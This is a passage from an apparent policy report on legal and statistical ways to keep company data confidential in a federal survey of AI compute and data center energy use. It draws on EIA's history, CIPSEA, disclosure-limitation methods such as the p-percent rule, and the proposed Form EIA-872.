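It rejected EIA's argument, however, and in March 1991 issued an opinion that EIA's statutes required the agency to release company-specific data to any federal agency that wanted them for official use, including law enforcement. Anderson and Seltzer found that EIA's website still presented this as policy more than a decade later. The opinion is hard to find. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1991), which advises the executive branch on the law, left it out of the preliminary volume of its selected opinions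 for that year, so most accounts, including this one, rely on descriptions of the opinion rather than on its reasoning.

The White House budget office (OMB) tried to strengthen confidentiality without new legislation. Its *Order Providing for the Confidentiality of Statistical Information* (1997) barred statistical agencies from using data collected exclusively for statistical purposes for anything else "unless otherwise compelled by law". That exception kept the order from solving EIA's problem, because the Justice Department had concluded that the law did compel disclosure. An executive order or a budget office rule can direct how agencies use their discretion, but it can't remove a duty that Congress has imposed. The order also covered only one of EIA's divisions at first, although OMB proposed extending it to the rest.

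CIPSEA solved this with a clause on EIA that changed the statutes behind the dispute over oil data. Without that clause, a CIPSEA pledge on an energy form might have given little protection. Congress also had wider reasons for passing CIPSEA. Agencies had been making different promises under different laws, and OMB thought this confused respondents and discouraged agencies from sharing data for statistical work.

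CIPSEA protects data that an agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality for exclusively statistical purposes. EIA still has to choose to give that pledge, and a company that answers a form without it gets only the older protection. That discretion suits EIA, which runs many surveys for different users. With an AI survey, whoever was running the agency at the time would decide the most contested question, so Congress would do better to settle it in the statute.

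It is also uncertain how well the stronger promise would hold up in a crisis. Anderson and Seltzer doubted that officials could resist "a sustained assault" if the public purpose seemed important enough. The closest recent test involved the census. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, gave investigators new powers to obtain records. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2010) concluded that those powers did not override census confidentiality, although the department's National Security Division had argued that a court might be able to order disclosure.

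The statisticians won that argument out of public view. KSL's *US legal opinion upheld privacy protections of census data* reports that the department released the opinion only after a four-year court fight with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a privacy group.

### The foreign investment surveys

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department agency that calculates gross domestic product, may be a better legal model for AI than EIA. Under a 1976 statute, now called the International Investment and Trade in Services Survey Act, it surveys American companies with operations abroad and American businesses in which a foreign owner holds at least 10% of the votes. It asks for figures that many of them would not publish, such as the sales, employment, research spending and internal transactions of individual subsidiaries.

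Answering is compulsory. Failing to report carries a civil penalty, which the statute set at $2,500 to $25,000 and the government has since raised for inflation. A willful refusal can lead to a year in prison. BEA may use the answers only for analytical or statistical purposes. The government may not use them for taxation, investigation or regulation, and BEA may not publish anything that identifies a company without its written permission. The statute also protects the copies that companies keep, which avoids the problem in the St. Regis case.

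These protections are all in the statute that creates the surveys, so a company does not have to check which promise is printed on its form. The statute makes one sensible exception, allowing the government to use the information in proceedings to enforce the reporting duty.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases for threats to national security, and the president can block them. The committee uses filings that the buyer and seller submit under a different law from the one governing the statistics. A foreign company that buys an American chip designer may therefore have to report the same purchase twice, once for statistics and once for the security review.

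This duplication takes up companies' time. More seriously, if the parties to a risky purchase never notify the committee, BEA might have a form describing the purchase but not be allowed to pass it on. Congress has evidently been willing to accept that for foreign investment, where the committee has other ways to find deals, but it might be less willing to accept it for AI.

### Contractors and researchers

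Most of the people allowed to see confidential data at EIA work for contractors rather than the government. Of the 574 people who completed EIA's annual CIPSEA training in 2018, 128 worked for the federal government and 446 for contractors. EIA had designated the contractors' staff as agents, so they may handle pledged data for statistical work and face the same criminal penalties as EIA's own employees. Among the contractors' staff, 195 collected or managed data, 112 worked on processing, analysis or design, and 139 provided computer support.

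EIA encrypts the data it exchanges with contractors. It requires contractors to keep papers in locked rooms or containers and to destroy them by methods such as burning, pulping or shredding. Some of the contract language is dated and still covers decks of punched cards.

CIPSEA's criminal penalties apply to people who disclose data willfully. They do little to stop hackers, and an American prison sentence will not deter a foreign intelligence service. EIA's pledge has included a line on cybersecurity since Congress required the government to screen traffic on federal networks for attacks. The existing precautions are probably adequate for data on petroleum stocks. A list showing where each frontier developer's chips are and how much computing its next model will use would be a much more attractive target, and an AI agency should probably give far fewer than 574 people access to it.

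Outside researchers can also apply to see confidential data, for example to study how individual companies respond to a price shock, which published totals can't show. According to PolicyRisk's *EIA Invites Comments on Safeguarding Confidential Energy Data* (2025), a researcher first applies through a web portal that serves many federal statistical agencies. The application must describe the project's methods and explain why public data are not enough.

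If EIA approves the application, the researcher's institution signs a data access agreement. Each team member completes the CIPSEA training and signs a nondisclosure agreement that includes a statement of US citizenship. EIA may also require a background check. The team must work at EIA's headquarters in Washington. EIA expects about 20 applicants a year, each spending about five hours on the security paperwork.

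Supervised access would be valuable for AI, because a small agency is unlikely to employ everyone who could spot an implausible figure for a training run. But a citizenship requirement would exclude many of the best AI researchers in the United States, and some of the others have worked for the companies whose returns they would read, or may want to work for them later. The agency could reasonably bar researchers from data on a recent or prospective employer. It would also have to check their results before release, since even a statistical table can reveal a single company's data.

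### The order against information silos

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directs agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records, data and computer systems so that they can find waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies must also share unclassified records with one another and remove internal guidance that hinders this sharing.

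On paper, CIPSEA data are safe from the order, because it applies only as far as the law allows and a president can't repeal a statute by executive order. Looking for fraud is plainly not a statistical purpose, so an official would need a company's consent to search its survey return for signs of it.

The order matters more for EIA's other surveys, where the statutes already favor sharing. Their confidentiality has depended partly on officials who were willing to refuse or delay. EIA refused the Justice Department before the 1991 opinion, and Ankeny resisted for months in 1957. An Administrator whom the president can fire would find it harder to refuse or delay after the president has ordered prompt access. The weekly petroleum returns are therefore probably less well protected than they were before March 2025, even though Congress has not changed the statutes that govern them.

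Someone with administrator access to an agency's network may be able to open files that the law forbids them to use, and a company would be unlikely to find out. CIPSEA lets an agency designate outsiders as agents, but only for statistical work under its supervision, so the agency could not lawfully designate someone to search for fraud.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used the order to obtain CIPSEA data from EIA. The best-known data-sharing disputes of 2025 concerned individuals' tax, benefit and Social Security records, which other laws govern. In December 2025 EIA was still planning to require researchers to sign agreements, take the training and work on site, so it had not relaxed its rules in response to the order. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order threatens confidentiality more directly, but it does not cover EIA.

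The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because officials kept the transfer of the Bureau of Mines files secret in 1958, and the wartime disclosure of names stayed hidden for more than 60 years. An AI statute could make a secret breach harder by requiring the agency to log every request from outside its statistical staff for identifiable data, and to notify the company and Congress before it hands over any data.

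## Publishing totals without exposing a company

A statistical agency can keep every survey return confidential and still reveal a company's figure by publishing a total. If only two companies mine copper in a state and the agency publishes the state's output, each can subtract its own output to learn the other's. The legal duty under CIPSEA covers this kind of inference as well as leaks, so an agency that pledges confidentiality under CIPSEA has to check whether its tables allow such inferences before it releases them.

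Competitors are the most likely to do the subtraction, because they know their own figures and roughly who else is in the business. But a total can expose a company even if no competitor contributed to it. *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for statistical agencies, gives the example of a region with one large mining company and 50 tiny ones, where the large company has 99% of the turnover. The regional total is almost the same as that company's turnover, so a rival in the next region can estimate it from the total just by knowing that the large company exists.

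Methods that keep published totals from exposing a company's data are called disclosure limitation. For business figures, agencies mostly use suppression, which means leaving a cell (a single entry in a table) blank or printing a W for "withheld". They first need a way to decide which cells are unsafe to publish.

### Three tests for an unsafe total

The minimum-respondent rule is the simplest. It treats a cell as unsafe if too few companies contributed to it, usually fewer than three. If only two contributed, each can work out the other's figure. A third contributor prevents any company from doing this exactly on its own, but if one of the three is tiny, the other two may still be able to estimate each other's figures very closely.

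Under a dominance rule, a cell is unsafe if the largest one or two companies account for more than a set share of the total. Checking only the largest company can miss an unsafe cell. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a total of 100,000 to which the top two companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The largest has half, so the total passes a test that allows one company up to 90%. But the second company can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that the largest contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2% above the true figure.

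The p-percent rule tests directly for how close the second company can get. A cell is unsafe if:

total − largest value − second-largest value < (p ÷ 100) × largest value

The second-largest company can estimate the leader's figure most closely because it has the most to subtract from the total. The remainder is the leader's figure plus those of the smaller companies, and only the smaller companies' figures keep it from revealing the leader's exactly. The rule requires their combined figure to be at least p percent of the leader's.

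Suppose five AI developers report their annual compute, in invented units, and the agency sets p at 15.

| Compute of the five developers | Total | Total minus the two largest | Limit (15% of the largest) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 25, 15, 12, 8 | 100 | 35 | 6 | Safe |
| 60, 34, 3, 2, 1 | 100 | 6 | 9 | Unsafe |

In the first case, the second developer subtracts its own 25 units from the total and learns that the leader used at most 75, nearly double the true figure of 40. In the second case, it subtracts its 34 units and learns that the leader used at most 66, which is within 10% of the true figure of 60. Both totals easily pass the minimum-respondent rule because five companies contributed to each.

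A dominance rule for the top two companies would also separate these cases. With p at 15, the matching threshold is about 87% of the total. The top two companies have 65% in the first case and 94% in the second. But *Magnitude tabular data* recommends the p-percent rule because the dominance rule sometimes withholds figures that are adequately protected.

EIA mainly uses the p-percent rule, according to *Best Practices and Challenges in Performing Disclosure Reviews* (Kinyon, 2024), a presentation by one of its statisticians. The value of p varies between surveys, and EIA keeps it secret. If companies knew that p was 15, they could infer from a withheld total that the smaller companies together had less than 15% of the leader's figure.

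The basic rule is too lenient if competitors already know something about the smaller companies. Statisticians can allow for this by assuming that the second company can estimate the smaller companies' combined figure to within q percent. The limit then rises to p ÷ q times the largest value. In the safe example above, if the second developer could estimate the combined figure for the three smallest to within 15%, the limit would be 40 units instead of 6, and the total would no longer be safe. Outside estimates of AI compute are probably not that accurate yet. Even Epoch AI's estimates of power at individual sites, which are easier to make, are often off by more than 15%. But as satellite images improve and executives disclose more, the same total would gradually become less safe to publish, even if the survey stayed the same.

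Companies can also combine what they know. The handbook chapter gives the example of a financial adviser who works for three of the four companies in a cell and can therefore work out the fourth company's figure. A cloud company that rents chips to several developers would be in much the same position, as would a chip maker that knows how many chips it sold to each customer.

### Why one gap needs others

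Withholding an unsafe cell does little good if readers can calculate its value from the rest of the table. In this invented example, an agency has withheld the South's total for training compute because one developer accounts for nearly all of it.

| Region | Training | Other uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| South | W | 25 | 35 |
| West | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Total | 70 | 90 | 160 |

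Readers can calculate the missing number as 35 − 25, or 10. The agency therefore has to withhold a second cell in that row, such as the 25 units for other uses in the South. But readers could still calculate that cell from its column, as 90 − 30 − 35, and then use it to get the 10. To prevent both calculations, the agency can also withhold the two figures for the East. Readers can then work out only that training in the South used between 0 and 30 units.

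The agency has withheld four cells to protect one. Statisticians call the other three complementary suppressions, and choosing them is hard in a large table because each one removes information that was safe to publish. They also have to check groups of withheld cells, because readers can still work out from the row for the South that its two missing figures add up to 35, so that sum has to pass the p-percent rule too.

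EIA does this by hand for simple tables and uses software for the rest. Kinyon reports that one program works well for two-dimensional tables but withholds too much or too little when tables have more dimensions or share totals with other tables. EIA adapted a Census Bureau program for those tables and began using it in February 2019 for its annual report on solar panel shipments, which had to be consistent with monthly figures it had already released. An AI agency that published both quarterly and annual figures would have the same problem, since three published quarters and an annual total reveal a withheld fourth quarter.

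### Comparing one total with the next

Two totals that are each safe to publish alone can reveal confidential information when compared. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), guidance for British officials, illustrates this with age groups. If one table counts people aged 15 to 19 and another counts those aged 15 to 18, the difference is the number of 19-year-olds. The same problem arises when a company joins a survey between two editions.

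Suppose four developers report 40, 25, 15 and 12 units, and the agency publishes a total of 92. The next quarter a fifth developer joins with 8 units, the others stay the same, and the agency publishes 100. Both totals easily pass the p-percent test, but anyone who knows that one developer joined can see that it used 8 units.

In practice the other developers' compute would also change, which makes the newcomer's figure harder to isolate. If they grew by 5%, the total would rise by 12.6 units, and a reader who attributed the whole rise to the newcomer would greatly overestimate its compute. A competitor would make a closer estimate because it can subtract its own growth from the total.

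Revisions are more likely to expose a company. If the fifth developer filed late, the agency would publish 92 and later correct the same quarter's figure to 100. No other company's figure would have changed, so the difference of 8 would be exactly what the late company reported. Nearly all of EIA's correction to its gas storage figure in December 2004 was due to one company's wrong file.

An agency can reduce the risk by waiting for every return and by not announcing how many companies answered. British law bars the Office for National Statistics (ONS) from publishing the exact number of business survey respondents in a cell when there are fewer than five. Withholding the number helps less in an industry whose leading companies are well known, because people would notice a new frontier developer and many would guess when it had first become large enough to report.

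### Other ways to protect a figure

The advantage of suppression is that every number the agency publishes is real. The alternatives let it publish something in place of the W, but each has a drawback. These drawbacks are fairly easy to see with the unsafe total above, where the developers are at 60, 34, 3, 2 and 1 units.

The agency could publish a range, such as "75 to 125 units". The second developer would know only that the leader used at most 91 units. But total compute could grow by half, from 80 to 120, without leaving the range, and growth is one of the main things policymakers want to know. Rounding is a milder version of the same method. ONS's *Overview of statistical disclosure control* compares rounding combined with a minimum count to random changes in individual cells. ONS used both methods for census figures, where most totals involve far more than five respondents. It acknowledges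 that such methods make data less useful.

The agency could also delay publication. A developer's compute figures from three years ago are much less useful to a rival than last quarter's, though they are also less useful to everyone else. But Kinyon notes that CIPSEA does not allow protection to expire after a set period. The Freedom of Information Act exemption that protects EIA's other surveys does allow this. If Congress wanted old AI figures to become public, it would have to say so in the statute.

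In its survey of alternative-fuel vehicles, EIA applied disclosure limitation to companies' projections for the coming year but not to figures for vehicles they had already supplied, according to its *Solicitation of Comments on the Disclosure Limitation Policy for Statistical Information*. The same distinction would make sense for AI, since a developer's plans for next year are usually more sensitive than its record for last year.

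An index shows growth without giving the level. The agency sets the first year at 100 and reports later years relative to it. This protects companies less than it seems to. If the leader goes from 60 units to 90 while its rivals stay at a combined 40, the index rises from 100 to 130, and informed readers will know which company grew. Anyone with a good estimate of the level in one year can also convert the index back into units for every other year.

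Wider categories are often the most practical choice. If the agency adds 50 units used by smaller AI companies to the unsafe total, the amount left after subtracting the two largest companies rises from 6 to 56, above the limit of 9. The new total is accurate and safe to publish, but it no longer describes frontier developers alone, and a change in it might come from companies that were not a concern.

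Adding noise means changing the figures slightly at random. One method multiplies each company's figure by a factor near, for example, 0.9 or 1.1 before adding them up. With thousands of companies the errors mostly cancel, so large totals stay accurate while small cells become unreliable. The errors may not cancel when there are only five companies. If the largest company has 60% of the compute and its factor is 1.1, the noise in its figure alone raises the total by 6%.

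By 2024, the Census Bureau had decided to switch from suppression to this kind of noise for the 2026 survey of manufacturers' energy use that it runs for EIA. Kinyon, speaking that year, was wary because people who use official data often want real figures, and because noise can hide a genuine change from one survey to the next. The noise for a large company generally has to go in the same direction every time, since changing its multiplier from 0.9 to 1.1 would look like growth of more than a fifth. The Commerce Department has since restricted the bureau's choice of methods, so the plan may have changed.

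Differential privacy is a stricter way of adding noise that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The agency adds enough randomness that removing any one respondent from the data would change the probability of any possible result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.72 and the agency chooses ε. A smaller ε gives more protection.

For a total, the standard method draws noise whose average size is:

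the most that one respondent could contribute ÷ ε

If one developer could contribute 60 units and ε is 1, the average error is 60 units. In an industry of 1,000 companies with a total of 10,000 units, that error is 0.6%, which hardly matters. For five developers with a total of 100 units, it is 60%, which makes the figure worthless. Raising ε to 10 would cut the average error to 6 units, but the guarantee would then permit a factor of about 22,000, which is very little protection. The method works by hiding one respondent among many, so it is poorly suited to an industry with so few developers.

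### What EIA does in concentrated industries

EIA has no single policy on protecting company data when it publishes totals. Kinyon counts almost 50 surveys with some legal protection for their data. CIPSEA covers everything companies report in 10 of them, and the Freedom of Information Act exemption covers selected items in almost 40. EIA applies the p-percent rule to some surveys, publishes company figures from others, and takes an intermediate approach with its best-known data.

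EIA tells companies on its weekly refinery form that it does not apply disclosure limitation to the statistics it publishes from their answers. It warns that some figures may come from fewer than three companies, or mostly from one or two large ones, so a "knowledgeable person" may be able to estimate what a particular company reported. The same policy covers all 17 petroleum supply surveys, though EIA still withholds individual companies' responses to most of them from the public.

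EIA can publish regional totals that one refiner dominates because the petroleum forms carry the weaker promise of confidentiality and give a clear warning. If it withheld all such totals, traders would lose much of the detail they rely on each Wednesday, and complementary suppressions would remove still more.

In a similar decision about renewable fuels, EIA's *Disclosure Limitation Policy for Statistical Information Based on Survey Data* states that applying disclosure limitation would keep many statistics from the public, while not applying it could let someone infer a company's answers.

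The exception has grown over time. EIA (2012) moved to end disclosure limitation for biodiesel production and stocks, to match its treatment of other petroleum data. It kept the older rules for the corn, soybean oil and other feedstocks that biofuel plants use, so EIA withholds some cells in its monthly feedstock table. In its April 2026 clearance request, EIA proposed dropping those rules as well. The change could reveal individual companies' figures, but EIA explained that the industry had repeatedly asked for more detail.

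EIA treats some items as public from the start. It may name companies when it releases their monthly oil imports, refineries' crude processing capacity and biofuel plants' production capacity. Capacity is reasonable to publish because competitors can often see the size of a plant but not how much of it is in use. A similar rule for AI could make the power capacity of each large data center public while keeping confidential how its chips are used.

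Uranium is the closest match to AI in the number of producers. At the end of each year since 2000, between two and seven US plants have been producing uranium concentrate. In early 2021, EIA said it could not release national production for the last quarter of 2020 because the figure had not met a threshold, according to World Nuclear News' *US uranium purchases slightly up for 2020*. EIA also withheld the average price of uranium sold by US producers each year from 2019 to 2022.

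EIA now publishes each plant's production by name. The *Domestic Uranium Production Report First-Quarter 2026* (2026) lists 1,039,075 pounds from six plants, 76% of it from the White Mesa Mill in Utah. The report doesn't explain the change, which might reflect the companies' consent or a different promise on the form.

These figures also show how the p-percent rule would work in a very small industry. If EIA had kept the plants' figures secret and set p at 15, it could have published the national total for four of the five quarters from January 2025 to March 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, plants other than the two largest produced 29,869 pounds, just below the minimum of about 30,935, so EIA would have had to withhold the total. Such gaps make a series awkward to use, and they would come when one or two producers pulled ahead, which is often when people are most interested.

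Withholding too many figures can also end a survey. The Department of Energy reported that EIA had suspended three surveys of petroleum prices and sales because their quality and value were declining relative to their cost. Mergers had left fewer independent companies, which forced EIA to withhold state figures increasingly often. A survey of five AI developers would have the same problem from the start.

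### What an agency could publish about five developers

An agency could probably publish one annual total for the compute that all frontier developers used, as long as their shares were fairly even. It might also be able to publish a total for training alone. Almost any further detail would produce table cells that cover only one or two companies. If five developers split their compute between four regions and three types of chip, the table would have 12 cells besides the totals. Many of those cells would probably be unsafe to publish, and the agency might have to withhold others so that readers couldn't work out the missing figures from the totals.

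The agency could not promise to publish even the annual total, because after one merger or the opening of one very large data center, readers might be able to work out a single company's figure from it. The agency would then replace the total with a "W" for "withheld", and competitors would learn from the change that the field had become more concentrated.

Figures on data centers would be easier to publish because there are more sites and more owners. But the agency would have to group sites by owner before applying any disclosure rule, because a handful of companies own much of the capacity. A state total covering three data centers would still expose a company that owned all three. National and regional totals should often be safe to publish, but the agency would have to withhold many state totals.

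Consent could help more than any statistical method. CIPSEA allows disclosure with a company's informed consent, and British law lets ONS publish with written consent. The p-percent rule can then protect only the companies that have not agreed. Suppose the leader in the unsafe example agrees to publication. The rule now protects the second developer, which has 34 units, so the limit falls to 15% of 34, or 5.1. The remainder of 6 exceeds this, so the total becomes safe to publish. The leader can estimate the second developer's compute only to within about 18%.

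Leaders might agree more readily than expected, since AI companies often boast about how many chips they have. They are less likely to agree when the figure is disappointing, so the agency should ask in advance for consent that covers several years.

*Magnitude tabular data* explains that statisticians compiling European foreign trade figures protect only traders that have asked for it, because the ordinary rules would remove a very large part of such detailed tables. Protecting traders only on request drew no serious complaints for a long time. It would achieve little for AI, because with only five developers, all of them would probably ask immediately.

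Without consent, a legal exception or public capacity figures, the published results would contain little detail. They would still improve on Epoch AI's free estimates, but perhaps not by enough to justify the cost of a compulsory survey if publication is its only purpose.

### Facts that are either true or false

All of these rules protect quantities. If a rival can estimate a developer's compute only to within 50%, the developer still has a useful secret. The p-percent rule can't similarly protect the fact that a developer has started a particular training run, because a rival who learns that fact has learned the whole secret.

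Suppose an agency publishes how many of the five developers currently have a training run above some very large size. A count of zero reveals that none of them has one, and a count of five reveals that all of them do. The Government Analysis Function makes the point about zeros for data that cover a whole population, where a zero means that nobody has the characteristic. If the count is one, the developer with the run learns that none of its four rivals has one, and the rivals learn that somebody has started.

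If the agency publishes zeros and withholds all other counts, readers can still infer from a W (for "withheld") that at least one run is under way. To prevent this, the agency would have to withhold the count every time, even when it is zero, or never produce the table.

Quantities can also reveal a very large training run. Such a run may occupy a big share of a developer's chips for months, so a jump in total quarterly training compute suggests that one has begun, even though the total might pass the p-percent test in both quarters. Publishing only annual figures would make the starting date less precise, but a large enough run would still be visible in the annual total.

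Differential privacy is the one method here designed to protect this kind of fact, since its guarantee covers whether a respondent is in the count. One company can change the count by only one, so with ε at 1 the average error is one developer. A rival who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular developer had started a run could become at most about 73% sure after seeing the result. But with only five developers, a count of two that might easily be one or three is not much use. And if the agency published a fresh count every quarter while the same run continued, four results could raise the rival's confidence to as much as 98%.

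## The federal survey of data center energy use

EIA first tried to survey data centers as part of its Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey (CBECS), which covers offices, shops, schools and similar buildings. The 2018 edition included a pilot to see whether EIA could publish separate figures for data centers, but only nine of 50 responded. In its *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021), EIA concluded that it would need both a high-quality survey frame and cooperation from the industry.

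A legal duty to answer can make up for some lack of cooperation. For the same study, EIA required electricity and gas suppliers to answer questions about the buildings they served, and it reports that more than 90% of them did. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of compulsion, because utilities already meter energy use and are used to EIA's forms. A legal duty also doesn't provide a sampling frame, the list from which a survey draws its sample. Data centers range from a closet of servers to a campus of large buildings, and no federal agency keeps a complete list of them.

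The government has no survey to draw on, so it relies on a model. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory start from shipments of computing equipment, estimate how much electricity each device uses in a year, and add cooling. They estimate that US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. The latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), projects 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the total, with scenarios ranging from 9.5% to 15.3%. A survey could check the estimate of current use that the projection starts from, but it can't do much to narrow disagreement about 2030.

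### The pilots of 2026

On 25 March 2026 EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilots. It had identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia and the District of Columbia, and asked each to report on at least one site. Companies in Texas and Washington state answered online, while EIA interviewed those in Northern Virginia and the District in person. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, cooling, servers and the site itself.

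Senators Warren and Hawley sent EIA their letter on the same day. Besides the figures on consumption, prices and AI servers, they wanted to know what deposits data centers pay to utilities, whether data centers can cut demand when the grid is short of power, and who pays for the new lines and substations they need. The senators asked EIA to commit to a mandatory annual survey and to make the information public.

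The senators were concerned about the electricity grid, and the letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) does not mention dangerous AI models. It cites a January 2026 assessment that ten of 16 grid areas faced an elevated or high risk of electricity shortfalls. It also cites a 4 March pledge by seven technology companies to supply or pay for the new power their data centers need. The senators wanted data partly to check whether those companies kept the pledge.

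Tristan Abbey, EIA's Administrator, replied on 9 April that EIA was running the pilots under a generic clearance, which requires them to be voluntary, and that the results would not count as official statistics (EIA, 2026). EIA wanted the first answers by May. It would then refine the questionnaire, try it in at least three more states, and finish both rounds by 30 September. After that, it planned to develop a mandatory survey through the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure.

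Abbey did not address some of the senators' requests in his letter. He listed topics including on-site power generation, the type and age of each data center, and power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity a whole site uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. He did not mention prices, deposits or the division between AI and ordinary cloud computing, and he did not promise to publish figures for individual sites.

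The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) announced on 15 April that EIA was planning a mandatory survey in response to the senators' request. The senators did get Abbey to call the planned survey mandatory in writing, but the announcement probably overstates their influence, since he had talked about surveying data centers in December and the pilots began on the day the senators wrote.

Abbey described the pilots to the Reuters reporter Laila Kearney as a "patchwork quilt" of findings that would eventually support a permanent survey. This approach was much slower and safer than the one EIA had taken with bitcoin miners in 2024. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results from the pilots at the end of November, two months after the second round was due to finish. The response rate would be especially useful. If most of the 196 companies answered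 voluntarily, EIA has solved one of the two problems it identified in 2021. A low rate would mean that EIA tested its questions on an unusually willing group, and the national form may have problems that the pilots didn't reveal.

### Form EIA-872

EIA proposed the national survey, formally the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872), in the Federal Register on 27 November 2026. It would cover every US data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt (MW). According to Voltgrid News, EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and spend a total of 12,200 hours doing so, at a cost of about $1.16 million. EIA would run the survey in 2027, asking about the previous year, and publish the results only in aggregate under CIPSEA. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

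EIA does not say in the notice whether companies would have to answer. They probably will, given Abbey's April letter, and a voluntary survey would make little sense after the 2018 pilot. EIA has the general power to compel answers about major energy consumption, so it could make the survey mandatory when it submits the form for clearance.

The 1 MW threshold could expose EIA to a legal challenge. One megawatt is roughly the demand of 800 households, based on the Congressional Research Service's figure of 80,000 households for 100 MW, and the operator of a site that size could argue that its consumption isn't "major". That argument would not help a company with a 500 MW campus, so EIA could lose a case over its smallest respondents and still collect nearly all the data of interest about AI. A 2025 Senate bill, the Clean Cloud Act, would settle the matter for annual electricity consumption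 alone, by giving EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency explicit authority to collect that figure from data centers.

EIA's definition of a data center includes separate buildings and clearly marked-off parts of larger buildings, along with their cooling and backup power, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts as a facility. This is sensible because an operator with one cooling plant for six buildings can't easily say how much electricity each building used. However, the number of data centers will be a poor measure of the industry's size, since a campus drawing hundreds of megawatts and a server hall drawing one could each count as one facility.

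EIA estimates an average burden of about 8.7 hours per response, far higher than the earlier estimate that bitcoin miners disputed. It may still be too low for a company that has never measured its cooling energy separately.

With the second notice and OMB's review still ahead, EIA probably won't have an approved form before April 2027. The first national figures may well not appear until 2028, and they would describe data centers as they were in 2026. That delay is tolerable for planning power lines, which take years to build, but it is a long time in AI.

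Form EIA-872 is part of a wider change in how EIA measures consumption. In May 2026, EIA (2026) also proposed an annual survey of manufacturers' energy use, which the law requires only every four years. When Abbey announced the data center pilots, he said that EIA's consumption surveys "were conceived decades ago" and that he wanted "faster cycles and finer detail". EIA will have to make these changes with about a third fewer staff than it had in 2024.

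### Asking the utilities as well

Congress has chosen a second way to collect much the same information. On 1 December 2026 it passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which requires EIA to extend Form EIA-861 to sites with computing loads. 商傳媒 reported this on 4 December without mentioning a signature by the president, so the requirement may not yet be law.

Utilities, not data centers, fill in Form 861. They use it to report their electricity sales, revenue and customers each year. A utility knows who its largest customers are and has a meter on each of them, so the change could help EIA find data centers that are missing from its frame. Depending on how much detail Congress and EIA require, it could also let EIA check what the data centers report:

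electricity used at the site = electricity bought + electricity generated on site − electricity sold

Suppose a data center reports using 800 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a year. Its utility reports selling it 600 GWh, and the operator reports that its own gas turbines produced another 150 GWh and that it sold none. The remaining 50 GWh is an error or came from a supplier that EIA doesn't know about. EIA needs both forms because the utility can't measure the turbines' output and the operator can misread its own meters. EIA can make this comparison only if utilities report each computing site separately. If they report one total for all such customers, EIA can compare only the totals for a utility's whole territory, and errors at different sites may cancel out.

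The change also raises a confidentiality problem. EIA publishes Form 861 data for each utility by name. Many data centers are in the territory of a small utility or rural cooperative with no other customer of the same kind, so publishing that utility's sales to computing sites would reveal how much electricity one company bought. EIA would then publish nearly the same figure that it keeps confidential on Form 872. To avoid this, it would have to withhold the new item for some utilities or collect it under a different confidentiality pledge.

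Electricity regulators are also collecting data on large computing loads. 商傳媒 reports that FERC has approved a proposal requiring utilities to enter customers that use at least 50 MW in a register of large loads. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability rules for the grid, has proposed standards for computing loads of the same size that connect at high voltage. A national total doesn't help a grid operator, which has to know which customer might suddenly cut its demand by 300 MW. A large data center may therefore report similar facts to a regulator and to EIA under separate rules, much as a foreign buyer of an American company does. The duplication is a nuisance, but it reduces the pressure on EIA to hand over its survey responses.

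### Whether to publish figures for each site

The senators and EIA agree on a mandatory survey but seem to disagree about who should see the answers. Warren and Hawley recommended making the information public "to establish confidence in EIA's surveys". In their April statement, they called it necessary to "hold data center companies accountable" for the effects on local communities, including whether technology companies pay their fair share of utility costs.

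By choosing to conduct the survey under CIPSEA, EIA has in effect proposed one that serves the senators' interest in grid planning but not their interest in accountability. National totals won't show whether a particular company kept the promise it made in March 2026, or whether households in one county are paying for a substation that serves one campus, and officials could not use the company's own survey response to check.

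*Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges Congress to direct EIA to set up a mandatory, standardized framework for more detailed reporting. Data centers would break down their electricity use between computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and between AI training and inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). This demand is easier to reconcile with confidentiality than the senators', because EIA could collect the breakdown from every site and still publish only national totals.

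Operators generally resist publicity for commercial and security reasons. Electricity is one of their largest running costs, and a rival that knew a site's hourly consumption could estimate how busy it was and how much spare capacity its owner had. Operators also have reason to hide the prices in their power contracts from the next utility they negotiate with. They argue that details of power feeds, backup generators and cooling would show an attacker how to shut a site down. Many have asked local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a project.

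These concerns are stronger for some figures than for others, and secrecy is sometimes claimed on weak grounds. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued a newspaper to avoid releasing the water consumption of Google's data centers, which it treated as a trade secret. The city gave up about a year later and released the figures. They showed that Google accounted for nearly 30% of the city's water use and that its consumption had tripled in five years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Residents had an obvious interest in this information, and it is hard to see what a competitor gained from it.

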